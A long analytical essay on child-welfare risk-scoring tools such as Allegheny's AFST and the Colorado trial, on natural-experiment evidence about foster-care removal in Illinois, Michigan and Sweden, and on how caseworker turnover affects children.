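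The 20-point gap depends on the threshold, and 15 produces almost the widest gap of any threshold from 10 upwards. A rule that investigated only children with the mandatory flag would have selected 36.9% of Black children and 22.5% of white children, a gap of about 14 points, and a threshold of 10 gives a similar gap. All of these rules were more unequal than the workers' decisions. The simulation used the first version of the AFST, which predicted repeat referrals. The current version does not, so simulating it might show a smaller gap.

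A wider gap would be justified if Black children in these referrals were in correspondingly greater danger, but the study does not test for this. Rittenhouse and colleagues estimated that 9 or 10 points of an 11-point gap before the tool was introduced were unwarranted, which suggests that differences in danger explained little of it. They used a different period and unit of analysis, but their figures would make a 20-point gap hard to defend.

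It is less clear that workers narrowed the gap by correcting the tool. The gap in their decisions was already 11.3 points before the tool was introduced, so staff who ignored the score would also have looked much fairer than the simulated rule. In interviews, five caseworkers said they allowed for bias in who gets reported, and others said they judged each referral as a whole. One supervisor called the smaller gap "not the intention, just the outcome". The interviews took place in July 2021, three years after the decisions they were meant to explain, and the researchers had shown staff the racial figures before asking about fairness.

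County officials called the research "hypothetical" and said that workers can always override the tool, according to WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns*, a 2022 Associated Press report. Allegheny County Department of Human Services still describes the AFST as a tool "to support, not replace, professional judgment". The officials' reply is correct, and the researchers had also presented their algorithm-only policy as hypothetical. But the county's defence then depends on staff feeling free to disagree with the tool, which is hard to reconcile with holding monthly meetings about how often they disagree with it.

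### Was the rule more accurate?

The GroupLens researchers counted a decision to investigate as correct if the child entered foster care within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. By this measure, the AFST alone would have been right 51.0% of the time, compared with 46.5% for workers with the AFST.

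Both figures look poor, since tossing a coin would score 50%. This is partly because the measure gives equal weight to missing a child and making a needless visit. The study's tables imply that only about one child in five had either outcome, so a county that investigated nobody would have been right almost 80% of the time.

Counting missed children and false alarms separately is more informative. Working back from the published totals, the rule would have sent roughly three quarters of the children who had one of these outcomes for investigation, while workers investigated about three fifths. For the other children, both rates were a little over half. On these figures, the rule would have missed fewer children with about the same rate of false alarms, as Meehl's followers would expect.

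The advantage is less decisive than it looks, because the measure counts the kinds of event that the AFST's first version predicted, not the immediate dangers that screeners look for. The workers' decisions also affected the outcomes. A decision to investigate can look right because the investigation led to a removal, and screening a family out may look wrong because it prompted a worried caller to ring again.

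In the same tables, supervisors did no better than chance at choosing which children with the mandatory flag to screen out, though the share of correct decisions is admittedly a poor measure. Workers were right for 37.5% of these children, compared with 32.1% if all had been investigated, which appears to support overrides. But when fewer than a third of a group have the outcome, screening out any of them is likely to raise the share of correct decisions. If supervisors had chosen the 21% they screened out at random, they would have been right for 0.79 × 32.1% + 0.21 × 67.9%, or nearly 40%.

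### The Colorado estimates

Grimon and Mills could not include a group in which the algorithm decided alone, because the legal grounds for an investigation do not always coincide with a high score. They simulated one instead, using the control group. They ranked the children by score and supposed that the county investigated the top 30%, the same share as the teams did. They then had to assign a level of harm to each child:

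| What the team did | What the rule would do | Harm assumed under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | Investigate | As observed |
| Screen out | Screen out | As observed |
| Investigate | Screen out | As observed |
| Screen out | Investigate | Observed harm minus *R*, but no lower than for a child with no relevant hospital visits |

Grimon and Mills tried a range of values for *R*, the unknown benefit of an investigation. They assumed, in the algorithm's favour, that its extra investigations prevent harm and that cancelling others causes none. Even so, children whose teams could see the score did better than this best case for any *R* below one standard deviation, which is twice the difference in harm between children in foster care and other children. For larger values, the two were about equal.

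The differences were not statistically significant. If *R* is zero, the simulated rule changes nothing, and the comparison repeats the trial's main result, a reduction in harm of 0.05 standard deviations that could plausibly be as small as 0.01. As *R* grows, the teams' advantage over the rule shrinks. The teams' decisions had almost no relation to the scores, so about 0.7 × 0.3, or 21%, of the children should belong to the group whom only the rule would investigate. For the rule to match the teams, *R*, the average improvement among those children, would have to be 0.24 standard deviations. That is a large effect to require, because many of them probably had no hospital visits to prevent. According to the paper's abstract, people and algorithm together "would outperform algorithmic automation", but the estimates don't justify so firm a claim about child harm.

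The simulation also does not rule out a better algorithm. Grimon and Mills tested another rule, impossible in practice, that ranked children by the harm they later suffered. It did better than the teams that had scores, but only if an investigation reduced harm by more than half a standard deviation.

They then considered a milder policy, a default like Allegheny's that would require an investigation at the highest scores. A default might have protected some of the children with a score of 20 whom teams screened out without the tool. But once teams could see the score, the children they screened out at 20 fared only slightly worse than average, so a default would have forced more investigations while preventing little additional harm. The improvement at that score has a *p*-value of 0.07, so this is only weak evidence against a default in Colorado.

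Estimating who would face investigation requires fewer assumptions. The rule would have investigated significantly more Hispanic children, and more children in families on food stamps, than teams without the score did. It would not have reduced harm to these children any more than teams using the score did. As in Allegheny, the algorithm alone would have produced less equal results than workers who could consult it, although this was a different model in a much whiter county.

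### An experiment that did replace people

Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026) directly tested replacing managers' judgement with an algorithm, though at Peru's environmental enforcement agency rather than in child welfare. In *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, they randomly assigned analysts to receive their lists of cases from a manager or from an algorithm. Separately, they gave randomly selected cases a suggested completion date. Replacing managers with the algorithm reduced the share of cases that analysts finished on time by 5 percentage points, while the suggested dates raised it by about 4.

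This supports the idea that managers know useful things that an algorithm does not. But assigning cases is a different task from judging danger to a child, and finishing on time doesn't show whether the analysts decided well. A different algorithm might also have matched the managers. The experiment is more useful as a model for child welfare researchers, because it measures the effects of advice and replacement separately.

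### Who answers for the decision

Simulations cannot settle whether a person should answer for the decision. A parent who loses a child can ask a caseworker for reasons and challenge them in court, but cannot question a formula. Officials could answer for a binding rule by publishing it and defending it in public, as legislators can with Michigan's. They would then be responsible for the policy, but that would not help a mother whose circumstances they had not foreseen.

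Keeping a worker nominally in charge does not solve this either. Just Tech's *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age* borrows Madeleine Elish's term "moral crumple zone" for workers who take the blame when a system they barely control fails. It asks whether such workers have the training to interpret the result, what pressure they face to accept it, and whether they have the right to reject it. Allegheny's screeners can ask a supervisor to override a flag. But a screener who barely understood the tool and followed a high score against their own judgement, as some admitted doing, would struggle to explain to a parent why the county had sent an investigator.

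## Natural experiments on removal: what foster care does to children and parents

A removal, whether prompted by a caseworker or a risk score, helps the child only if foster care turns out better than staying at home would have. Nobody can observe both outcomes for the same child. Economists have worked around this by studying places where families are assigned largely by chance to investigators or judges, some of whom are much more willing than others to remove a child.

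### Why simple comparisons mislead

Close to one fifth of American prisoners are former foster children, according to *Is There a Foster Care-to-Prison Pipeline?* (Baron and Gross, 2022), and about 70% of those who age out of care have at least one arrest by age 26. These figures alone don't show whether foster care is a cause, because agencies remove children when they think something is badly wrong at home, and years of neglect could lead to prison whether or not a child enters care.

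Comparing foster children with other children whom the agency investigated is fairer, but it can still be biased. Investigators see things that never reach a database, and they tend to remove the children in most danger, which can make removal look more harmful than it is. But if investigators are good at picking the children who will gain most from foster care, those children's results will make removal look better than it is for a borderline child.

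In Michigan, 21% of investigated children who entered foster care had an adult arrest by age 19, against 14% of those who did not. After adjusting for the children's backgrounds, school records and neighbourhoods, the gap was 4 percentage points. But when Baron and Gross used the chance assignment of investigators to estimate the effect of removal, they found that removal appeared to reduce arrests.

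### Strict and lenient investigators

Many child welfare offices assign investigations in rotation, so the next family goes to the next investigator on the list. Suppose a strict and a lenient investigator each receive 1,000 children this way, and the two groups are alike. The strict investigator removes 50 children and the lenient one removes 20. Years later, police have arrested 156 of the first group and 150 of the second. The 30 extra removals led to six extra arrests, so removal raised a borderline child's chance of arrest by 6/30, or 20 percentage points:

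effect of removal = (arrest rate, strict − arrest rate, lenient) / (removal rate, strict − removal rate, lenient)

= (15.6% − 15.0%) / (5% − 2%) = 0.2

This result applies only to the 30 borderline children, whom the strict investigator would remove and the lenient one would leave at home, not to the 20 whom both would remove or the 950 whom both would leave. Borderline children are still important because they are the most affected when an agency tightens or relaxes its standards.

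The method depends on the rotation being close to random. Researchers therefore drop sexual abuse cases, which usually go to specialists, and repeat investigations, which often go back to the same investigator. They also have to assume that strict investigators would generally remove any child a lenient one would. The most doubtful assumption is that investigators affect children only through removal. If strict investigators also send more parents to drug treatment, or call the police more often, researchers will wrongly attribute the effects of those actions to foster care.

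The estimates are also imprecise. In the example, the difference in arrest rates has a standard error of about 1.6 percentage points from chance alone. Dividing by 3% raises the standard error to about 53 points, more than twice the estimated effect of 20 points. Researchers need tens of thousands of cases, and even then their margins of error are wide.

The method also measures how much discretion matters. In *Temporary Stays and Persistent Gains*, Gross and Baron (2021) found that Michigan investigators removed about 3% of children on average. An investigator at the 90th percentile of strictness would remove about 5.4%, and one at the 10th percentile in the same area about 0.9%. Part of that gap is luck, but getting the stricter investigator still raised a child's chance of removal by about 2 percentage points. These investigators all completed the same 22-question risk assessment. Some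 of its questions were subjective, and Gross and Baron cite Emily Bosk's finding that investigators often changed their answers to get the risk level they already had in mind.

### Illinois in the 1990s

Joseph Doyle was the first to apply the method to foster care on a large scale. Doyle's *Child Protection and Child Outcomes* (2007) covers Illinois children whom the state first investigated between 1990 and 2001, when they were roughly 5 to 15 years old. All were on Medicaid. For borderline children, the estimated effects of removal were bad:

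| Outcome | Average in the sample | Estimated effect of removal | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearing in juvenile court (Chicago area) | 17% | +35 points | 14 |
| Teenage motherhood | 35% | +29 points | 17 |
| Quarterly earnings as a young adult | $1,044 | −$1,296 | $626 |

The results for juvenile court and earnings are statistically significant at the 5% level, and the result for teenage motherhood only at the 10% level. All three estimates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval for juvenile court runs from about 8 to 62 percentage points. The estimated earnings loss is larger than the average earnings in the sample, which is possible only if borderline children would have earned more than average had they stayed at home. Doyle recommends caution about the size of the effects and concludes that large benefits from removing these children are unlikely. The data support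 that conclusion better than they support any particular estimate of the harm.

Doyle (2008), in *Child Protection and Adult Crime*, followed 23,254 children from outside the Chicago area into adulthood. Police arrested 26% of them between 2000 and 2005. Removal raised a borderline child's chance of arrest by 39 percentage points under one statistical method and 22 under another, and raised the chance of a prison sentence by about 20 points under both. If one in ten borderline children entered care, the smaller arrest estimate would imply that 46% of those removed were arrested, compared with 24% of those left at home.

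### Michigan after 2008

Gross and Baron studied 242,233 investigations of Michigan schoolchildren between 2008 and 2016 and found instead that removal helped borderline children. Without removal, 25.5% of these children were the subject of another maltreatment investigation in a given later year, and removal cut this by 13.2 percentage points. It cut confirmed maltreatment by 5.3 points, or about half. Removed children attended school for about ten more days a year, and their maths scores rose by 0.36 standard deviations, though this last result is significant only at the 10% level.

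As in Northampton, investigations may have fallen partly because children were in care, but that problem is smaller here. Removed and other borderline children did about equally well in the first year, and the gains appeared roughly three to five years after removal, when most removed children had gone home. Better attendance also makes it less likely that people had stopped reporting these families.

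Baron and Gross then studied crime, using 118,273 investigations of children aged 6 to 16. Among borderline children, removal reduced the chance of an arrest by age 19 from 37% to 12%, of a conviction from 35% to 7%, and of being locked up from 26% to 5%. The reduction in convictions came almost entirely from boys and from children under 12.

These estimates are probably too large. About 8% of all investigated children who stayed at home had a conviction by age 19. For the estimates to be right, borderline children who stayed at home must have been convicted at more than four times that rate. They may well have faced more danger than the typical investigated child, but a gap that wide suggests that some of the estimated benefit is noise. The 95% confidence interval for convictions runs from a fall of about 9 percentage points to a fall of 47. Even a 9-point fall would be an important benefit,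 and it is hard to reconcile with the increase in crime that Doyle found in Illinois.

### Sweden

*Surviving Childhood* (Helénsdotter, 2025) uses the assignment of judges rather than investigators. Swedish courts decide on removal when the parents or the child do not consent, and they assign these cases to judges in rotation. The judge typically sees the family for an hour at most and, with three jurors, decides only whether to remove the child, so the judge is less likely to affect the child in other ways. Helénsdotter transcribed 26,579 court decisions made between 2001 and 2019 and linked them to national records of deaths, hospital stays and crime.

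Without removal, a borderline child had a 1.8% risk of dying by the year they turned 19. Removal raised that risk by 6.8 percentage points, mostly through suicides while the child was still in care. Among children aged ten or older, the risk of suicide had clearly risen by the ninth month. Before that, planned psychiatric appointments had fallen and hospital admissions for mental illness had risen. Removal also increased crime, especially violent and sexual offences, in the first year.

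Taken literally, the estimate means that about one in 12 borderline children died after removal. The exact figure is uncertain because deaths are rare and borderline children are a small group. But the changes in psychiatric care may plausibly explain the suicides. A child who moves to another area has to join a new provider's queue, and more than half of children wait over a month for a first appointment. Helénsdotter also examined official files on deaths from unnatural causes. Poor care, such as interrupted treatment or inadequate supervision, contributed to over half of these deaths, and violence or harmful influence from other young people contributed to 20%.

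In the University of Gothenburg's *Research finds increased risk of suicide and crime after court-ordered child removal* (2024), Helénsdotter warned against treating the findings as a reason to end court-ordered care and said results could be very different for voluntary placements. About 30% of Swedish children in care were placed without consent.

### Why the results differ

| | Illinois | Michigan | Sweden |
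|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations or court cases | 1990–2003 | 2008–2016 | 2001–2019 |
| Whose strictness varied | Investigators | Investigators | Judges |
| Typical stay in care | Three to four years | A year and a half | Two years |
| Where children lived | About half went first to relatives | 55% of borderline children went first to relatives, 12% to group homes | Half spent time in a group home or institution within six months |
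| Effect on borderline children | More crime, lower earnings | Less maltreatment and crime, better schooling | More deaths, mental illness and crime |

Length of stay is the most convincing explanation for the difference between the two American states. In 1998, the median stay was 36 months in Illinois and 13 in Michigan. If children benefit mostly after they return to a safer home, a child who spends four years in care has less time to benefit. A 1997 federal law has since pushed all states to shorten stays, generally by requiring them to end parents' rights once a child has spent 15 of the previous 22 months in care.

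Gross and Baron also cite placement stability and the growing use of placements with relatives, but these explanations are weaker. About 45% of Illinois foster children lived in three or more homes in 1998, as did 48% of Michigan's borderline children, although moves may not have been counted the same way in both figures. Illinois already placed about half of its foster children with relatives initially, almost the same share as Michigan.

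Borderline children may also have been in less danger in Illinois. In Doyle's adult crime study, 16% of investigated children were removed, compared with about 2% in Michigan. A state that removes more of the children it investigates may remove more who would have been safe at home. However, Baron and Gross note that both states placed a similar share of all children in foster care, about three in every 1,000, so Michigan may have investigated many more families who were never likely to lose a child.

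The effects of removal seem to vary with age in several places. Michigan's gains were concentrated among younger children. In Illinois, the estimated rise in juvenile court appearances was 8 points for children under ten and 45 for older ones. Anthony Bald and colleagues, whose Rhode Island study Baron and Gross summarise, found substantial gains in schooling for girls under six and no clear effect for boys or older girls. Gross and Baron criticised an early draft of that study for including only cases in which the investigator had confirmed maltreatment. Strict investigators may confirm milder cases than lenient ones do, in which case the two groups' confirmed cases are not comparable. When Gross and Baron restricted their own data the same way, the estimated benefits became much smaller, so the Rhode Island study may have missed some gains.

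The borderline children in Sweden were often teenagers, and about half of all the children in the data had come to court at least partly because of their own behaviour, such as drug use or crime. They then lived in institutions with other troubled young people. In Michigan, by contrast, the typical borderline child went to live with a grandmother or a foster family and returned home 18 months later.

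The effect of removal also depends on what happens to children who stay. In Michigan, investigators could refer families to food banks, parenting classes or drug treatment without removing the child. Gross and Baron found little sign that these referrals improved children's outcomes. Removal may therefore have looked beneficial partly because the help available at home was poor. Gross and Baron conclude that agencies need to support families better to reduce foster care safely. In Sweden, authorities must keep offering support when a court refuses removal, but families can decline it.

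### What happens to parents

Gross and Baron think that parents' improvement explains most of children's gains from foster care in Michigan. About 85% of the borderline children who left care returned to their parents and to similar neighbourhoods and schools. Adults who had maltreated a child were also less likely to face a new allegation years later if the agency had removed that child. Parents have to satisfy a judge to get their children back, which may give them a stronger reason to finish drug treatment than a caseworker's referral would.

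This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect because the researchers had no data on how the parents behaved at home. Marie-Pascale Grimon, who later co-wrote the paper on the Colorado trial, studied parents directly in 2020. As Gross and Baron report, Grimon found that opening a case without removing the child led more mothers to get treatment for mental illness or addiction in the short run, but had no effect on their contact with the criminal justice system or their use of social services over the next six years. This fits the idea that services alone change little, but it does not show that removal changes more.

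Evidence on how removal affects parents is mixed. Helénsdotter found little sign that it damaged birth parents' health in Sweden, and reports that two American studies had conflicting results on whether it affects crime among parents accused of maltreatment. Hospital and police records are a poor measure of what losing a child does to a parent, because a mother can grieve for 18 months without appearing in either.

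### Predicting removal is not predicting benefit

As with investigations, the benefit of removal is a different quantity from the risk that a score estimates:

benefit = chance of serious harm at home − chance of serious harm in foster care

Suppose the hungry seven-year-old and a 15-year-old girl both score 19, and 40% of children with that score enter care. The boy has a 40% chance of serious harm if he stays at home and a 10% chance if he moves in with his grandmother, so removal would lower his risk by 30 percentage points. The girl has a 20% chance of serious harm at home and a 35% chance in the only available placement, a group home far from her psychiatrist, so removal would raise her risk by 15 points. Even if the model's 40% is accurate, it gives the agency no reason to treat the two children differently. If the agency removed both, their average risk would fall from 30% to 22.5%,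 and an evaluation that reported only the average would show a benefit and miss the harm to the girl.

A model can predict an agency's removals accurately without showing whether they help children. It could have done so equally well in Illinois in the 1990s and in Michigan 20 years later, although removal seems to have harmed borderline children in Illinois and helped them in Michigan. Predicting injuries instead of removals would measure danger better, but it would still leave out how the child would fare in care.

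A high score could still roughly indicate which children would benefit from removal if those most likely to be removed also gained the most. Doyle partly tested this. He used facts such as the child's age, the allegation and who reported it to predict each child's probability of removal, much as a simple risk score would, and split the children at the median. Removal raised juvenile court appearances by 70 points in the low-probability group and by 17 points in the high-probability group, though the smaller increase could be due to chance. This suggests that removing low-scoring children is especially risky. But removal seemed to reduce employment only in the high-probability group, and neither group clearly benefited.

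In Michigan, Baron and Gross found that removal reduced convictions most among children whom even lenient investigators would have removed for reasons not recorded in the data. They found no clear benefit for children whom only the strictest investigators would have removed. The estimates are uncertain and cover a narrow range of cases. If they are right, investigators notice things missing from administrative records that help identify which children will benefit from removal. That would be a better argument for keeping their discretion than the general claim that they know the family.

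Researchers could estimate the benefit of removal at each score by comparing children with the same score who had strict or lenient investigators, but this would require a lot of data. Baron and Gross's estimate for convictions has a standard error of 9.5 points with 118,273 investigations. Dividing those cases equally among 20 scores would raise the standard error for each score to roughly 42 points, too large to distinguish a large benefit from a large harm. When Northampton's supervisors placed more of the highest-scoring children in foster care, they therefore had to judge for themselves whether each child would be better off there.

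## Workforce studies: caseworker turnover and children's outcomes

An agency that relies on caseworkers' judgement needs them to stay long enough to develop it. Edwards and Wildeman (2018), in *Characteristics of the frontline child welfare workforce*, traced 139,921 American caseworkers between 2003 and 2015 and found that the median worker stayed in the job for about 1.8 years, a few months longer than children in borderline cases in Michigan typically spent in foster care. If losing control over decisions makes workers leave sooner, risk scores could harm children in a way that tests of the scores' accuracy would not detect. There is some evidence, most of it weak, that departures harm children, but researchers have barely studied whether risk scores cause departures.

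### How many workers leave

Edwards and Wildeman put annual turnover in the median state at between 14% and 22%. Turnover can be that low even when most caseworkers' careers are short. In an agency with ten jobs, for example, the same eight people might hold eight of them for 12 years while the other two jobs change hands every year. Annual turnover would be 20%, but 24 of the 32 people who worked there during that time would have stayed for only a year.

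Recent figures from some states are higher, especially for junior staff. The Florida Department of Children and Families lost 628 front-line investigators in the 2024–25 financial year, or 48% of its posts at that grade, compared with 13% for senior investigators. The front-line rate had been 64% the year before, but much of the improvement came from adding posts. Departures fell by only 10%, which would have lowered the rate to 58% if the number of posts had stayed the same.

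In Virginia, two in five entry-level positions turn over each year and as many as 650 family services jobs are vacant at any time, according to the Virginia Department of Social Services' *Cost of Child Welfare Turnover Report*. An agency that hires fast enough can reduce vacancies even while people keep leaving. West Virginia cut its vacancy rate for child protection workers from 27.3% in 2023 to 8.5% in September 2025, and LOOTPRESS, a local news site, reports that turnover improved too.

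Comparisons between places are rough because agencies calculate turnover differently. Milwaukee began 2004 with 233 case managers, hired 101 and lost 129. Its official turnover rate, published by the Wisconsin Legislature, was 38.6%, which is the number who left divided by the starting staff plus new hires. Dividing by the starting staff alone gives 55%. *Review of Turnover in Milwaukee County* (Flower, McDonald and Sumski, 2005) reported rates of 34% to 67% at the same agencies. These are also the lowest and highest shares of staff with less than a year in the job, so the report may have treated the share of new staff as the turnover rate.

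### Why they leave

The Florida department blames turnover on unpredictable hours, tight deadlines, high caseloads and exposure to trauma. Virginia's report focuses on vicarious trauma, the distress that builds up from dealing with other people's suffering. *Missouri child abuse investigators are overwhelmed again* (Quinn, 2026) reports that caseloads have surged in some areas and that workers say new checklists, consultations and supervisory reviews make cases slower to resolve. Ashley Allen, an investigator in Joplin, quit in April because of an overwhelming caseload.

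*Extent, trajectory, and determinants of child welfare turnover and exit destinations* followed front-line workers in Florida over time and recorded which of them left. Within three years, 60% had left the field, and very few came back. Most of those who left gave reasons related to the job or the agency, and workers whose organisation supported them were more likely to stay.

Most other research is based on workers' reports of whether they want to leave. *A meta-analysis of turnover intention predictors among U.S. child welfare workers* (Kim and Kao, 2014) combined 22 such studies. The table also draws on a conference summary of the same work, *Meta-Analysis of Turnover Intention Among Child Welfare Workers*.

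| Predictor | Link with wanting to leave |
|---|---|
| Commitment to the agency, job satisfaction | Strongest |
| Perceived fairness, agency policy | Fairly strong (correlations around 0.4) |
| Stress and burnout | Medium to strong |
| Autonomy, sense of inclusion | Medium |
| Support from the agency, supervisors, colleagues or a spouse | Varies |
| Caseload | Little |
| Age, race and gender | Little or none |

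Autonomy therefore matters, but less than several other factors. By a common convention, a medium correlation is about 0.3, which accounts for 9% of the variation in workers' wish to leave, while a correlation of 0.4 accounts for 16%. The ranking probably understates the importance of autonomy a little, because being unhappy in a job is nearly the same thing as wanting to leave it, and lack of control may be one source of the unhappiness. *Workplace support, job autonomy, and turnover intention*, which used a 2019 survey of child welfare workers in China, found that job satisfaction accounted for part of the link between autonomy and the wish to leave.

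The caseload result is surprising, given what workers like Allen say. Colleagues in one office often carry similar caseloads, so a survey of that office will show little connection between a worker's caseload and their wish to leave, even if the whole office is overloaded. The most overloaded workers may also have quit before the survey. And 15 straightforward families can be less work than eight in crisis. I don't think the finding justifies raising caseloads.

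Turnover and high caseloads also worsen each other. If ten workers have 15 families each and two of them quit, the remaining eight have nearly 19 each until the agency hires replacements. The effect of pay is just as hard to isolate. In Milwaukee, investigators employed by the state started on $31,825 and fewer than 10% left each year, while case managers at private agencies started on between $27,000 and $30,171 and left far more often. But investigators also worked with each family for less time and had more professional standing, while case managers complained that court staff called them "lay people".

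### The Milwaukee figures

Flower and colleagues are the usual source for the claim that turnover keeps children in foster care. In a study of 679 children who entered care in Milwaukee after the start of 2003 and left by September 2004, they reported that 74.5% of children with one worker achieved permanency, compared with 17.5% of those with two workers and 0.1% of those with six or seven. For three to five workers, Youth Today's *Caseworker Turnover Hurts Kids and Agencies* gives a range from 5% down to 0.3%. It describes turnover as drastically reducing, or even "statistically" killing, some children's chances of a permanent home.

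The percentages are almost certainly shares of the children who left care, since they add up to about 100%. About three quarters of these children had had one worker, and a single child had had six or seven. The percentages cannot be success rates. A success rate that rounds to 0.1% requires at least 667 children for each success, so nearly all 679 children would need to have had six or seven workers. Because all 679 had left care, the data cannot show how likely a child was to leave.

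To estimate that chance, we also need to count the children who stayed in care. Of the 2,899 still in care in September 2004, 40% had had more than one worker. Adding them to the 679 who left gives a rough exit rate of 23% for children with one worker and 13% for the rest. This gap is much smaller than the one between 74.5% and 17.5%, but it is still biased because many of those who stayed had entered care before 2003.

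Children who stay in foster care longer have more time to be assigned a new caseworker. Suppose every foster child has a 5% chance of a change of worker each month, and the changes do no harm. The chance of having had only one worker is 81% for a child who goes home after four months (0.95⁴) and 36% for a child who goes home after 20 months (0.95²⁰). Children with fewer workers will therefore have left sooner on average, even though the changes made no difference. Difficult cases may also wear workers out, in which case the delay helps to cause the turnover.

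### Newer studies

In an Illinois trial, the state randomly assigned agencies to offer young foster children therapeutic programmes or the usual services, then gave each child the next available provider in rotation. Among 1,662 children, 81% had more than one worker and about 20% were reunited with family. Children in the programme group were over 50% more likely to be reunited. The National Child Welfare Workforce Institute's *The Impact of Turnover on Families Involved in Child Welfare* highlights another result, that children with fewer workers were more likely to be reunited. The trial is sometimes treated as stronger evidence on turnover, but it did not randomly assign how many workers each child had.

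The study randomly assigned children to programmes but not to a number of workers, so its comparison by number of workers is observational. The analysis accounted for how long each worker held the case, which is better than a simple count, but children who went home early still had less time to lose a worker.

A 2025 analysis of 27,509 completed stays in care and 1,926 caseworkers examined what workers do when they are about to quit, adjusting for differences between cases, workers, counties and years. Overall, 61% of the children left care within 15 months. The odds of this were 33% lower if the worker was within six months of quitting and 55% lower if the worker was within a month of quitting. Applied to the overall rate, these reductions would lower it from 61% to about 51% and 42%, respectively. Each additional worker on a case was associated with 73% lower odds of the child leaving care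 within 15 months.

The last figure has the same flaw as Milwaukee's. The results for departing workers may share it, since a longer case is more likely to still be open when its worker leaves. The odds that a child returned to their parents were also 35% higher when the worker was about to quit. Workers may try to finish what they can before they leave, or may lack the time to arrange an adoption. The reason matters to the child, and judging between the two explanations would depend on how many of these children later came back into care.

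*Assessing the moral and fiscal costs and impact of workforce instability* (McFadden, MacLochlainn and colleagues, 2026) examined records of nearly 3,000 children in Northern Ireland. About 61% had had two to four previous social workers, and 16% had had five or more. Children in the most deprived areas had more changes, even after the researchers adjusted for age, sex and how long services had been involved. This adjustment deals with much of the problem in the Milwaukee data, but the analysis does not measure how losing workers affects children.

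Yet annual turnover among these social workers was only 6.6%. At that rate, a worker has less than a one-in-five chance of leaving within three years, so resignations probably explain only a minority of the changes. The rest must come from causes such as transfers between teams, promotions and sick leave. An agency could therefore keep all its staff and still move children from worker to worker. Flower and colleagues made a similar point when they urged Milwaukee not to transfer cases merely to fit new office boundaries.

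Turnover could also affect children by leaving decisions to less experienced caseworkers. A University of Utah dissertation found that more experienced caseworkers were less likely to remove children. The workforce institute summarises a survey in which newer staff tended to prioritise child safety, while longer-serving staff tended to prioritise keeping families together. These differences may arise because people who dislike removing children stay longer, or because experience changes their minds. Newer screeners in Allegheny also followed the risk score a little more closely, so high turnover may give a score more influence without any change in policy.

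*The effects of child protection social worker turnover*, a review of research from the past four decades, found only eleven studies of how turnover affects children and families. It concludes that turnover contributes to placement disruption and delays permanency. This is plausible, but the studies described here do not establish the size of the effect. A better design would compare children whose workers left for reasons unrelated to the workers' caseloads, such as a spouse's new job, with other children who had been in care for the same length of time when the worker left.

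### What young people say about losing workers

Turnover affects children's relationships as well as permanency. *If you can't be with this client for some years* (Curry, 2019) draws on a two-year study of relationships between young people in care and the professionals responsible for them. The young people described turnover as frequent and abrupt, and experienced it as the loss of a relationship. In Philadelphia, Lexi Andino usually learned of a change from a stranger on the phone. "They would just tell me I'm getting a new caseworker," Andino told Metro Philadelphia. A child in Milwaukee, meeting a tenth worker in five years, did not want to know the worker's name and chose to use "Number Ten" instead.

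Care leavers in Northern Ireland told McFadden and colleagues that they had to keep retelling painful histories to new people, and some stopped engaging because they expected each worker to leave. Parents said that agreed plans stalled and assessments started again. Social workers also help children in care put together an account of their own lives, and this work was sometimes lost permanently when the worker left.

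In a 2010 study that the workforce institute summarises, some young people saw a change of worker as a second chance. This makes sense if the previous relationship was bad, and it is a reason to let young people ask for a new worker. It is a weak defence of turnover, though, because turnover also takes away good workers.

### What has helped

The best evidence on retaining caseworkers concerns training. *The influence of field-based training on caseworker turnover* studied 2,365 caseworkers hired by a large American state as it moved initial training from the classroom to the field. Among workers responsible for children in state custody, those trained in the field had 39% lower odds of leaving within 18 months. If 40% of classroom-trained workers left, for example, about 29% of field-trained workers would. Field training had no detectable effect on departures among investigators or among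 workers who help families keep their children at home, though field-trained workers in both groups reported higher job satisfaction. The state did not assign the training at random, so other changes during the transition may have contributed to these differences.

The evidence that raising pay reduces turnover is weaker. Turnover at Utah's child welfare agency, DCFS, was 32.2% in 2019. Legislators funded raises for front-line staff in 2021 and 2022, and the agency reached its target of 25% by mid-2024. But turnover first rose for five quarters from mid-2021, when workers across the American economy were changing jobs unusually often. Some of the later fall would probably have happened without the raises.

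Short-term improvements in turnover may not last. In the year after the Milwaukee report, the official turnover rate was 33.4%. It fell to 25.5% in 2006, then rose to 34.2% in 2007 and 34.8% in 2008.

Agencies can also try to reduce delays directly, as New York City did by lowering caseloads at the private agencies that run its foster care. In *Caseload Reductions in New York City*, Wulczyn, Feldman and Huhr found that children's rate of exit to permanency then rose by 9% and the median stay fell from 525 days to 475. They projected that returning to the old caseloads would leave 425 more children in care and cost $90 million over five years. The changes in exit rate and median stay are consistent, since a 9% higher exit rate would by itself cut a 525-day median to about 482 days. However, the study only compared outcomes before and after the change. It also doesn't show that fewer workers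 quit, since lower caseloads give workers more time for each family even if nobody stays in the job longer.

### Do algorithms affect retention?

No published study appears to have measured whether a risk score changes how many caseworkers leave. The randomised trials could not have measured this because the same workers handled cases with and without scores, so there was no group of workers without the tool to compare them with.

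The indirect evidence is mixed. Low autonomy is moderately associated with wanting to leave, and some Allegheny screeners felt pressure to follow scores they disagreed with. Staff in Wisconsin resented CANS, and Saxena and Guha report that most case managers there quit within two years, but agencies without such tools lose workers just as fast. A score might also make the job more bearable if workers feel less alone in their responsibility for a frightening decision. Since perceived fairness predicts the wish to leave better than autonomy does, how managers treat workers who override a score may affect turnover more than the score itself.

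A trial in one agency would be too small to show whether a risk score reduces caseworker turnover. If 30% of workers normally leave each year and a tool cut that to 25%, researchers would need about 1,250 workers with the tool and 1,250 without it to have a good chance of detecting the difference. They could instead use the state records that Edwards and Wildeman used to follow individual workers, and compare turnover in counties that adopted a score early with turnover in counties that adopted one later.

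Developers of child welfare models have mostly ignored the workforce too. *A Human-Centered Review of the Algorithms* (2020) found that only two of about 50 papers used facts about the agency, such as staffing vacancies, and only one used facts about the caseworker, such as caseload or training. Without this information, a model may attribute to the family a delay that happened because the caseworker quit. Baron, Lombardo and colleagues (2024) do consider staff in proposing a new way to assign investigators to cases. They constrain the new system because of concerns about burnout and turnover, but they do not measure retention as an outcome.

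It is easier to see how AI tools that draft notes or summarise files could help agencies keep staff, because they could reduce paperwork. A tool might record a home visit and draft a case note for the worker to correct and sign. Many of Milwaukee's case managers had taken the job to work with children and had not known that they would spend most of their time on paperwork. But no study appears to have tested whether these tools reduce turnover in child welfare either.

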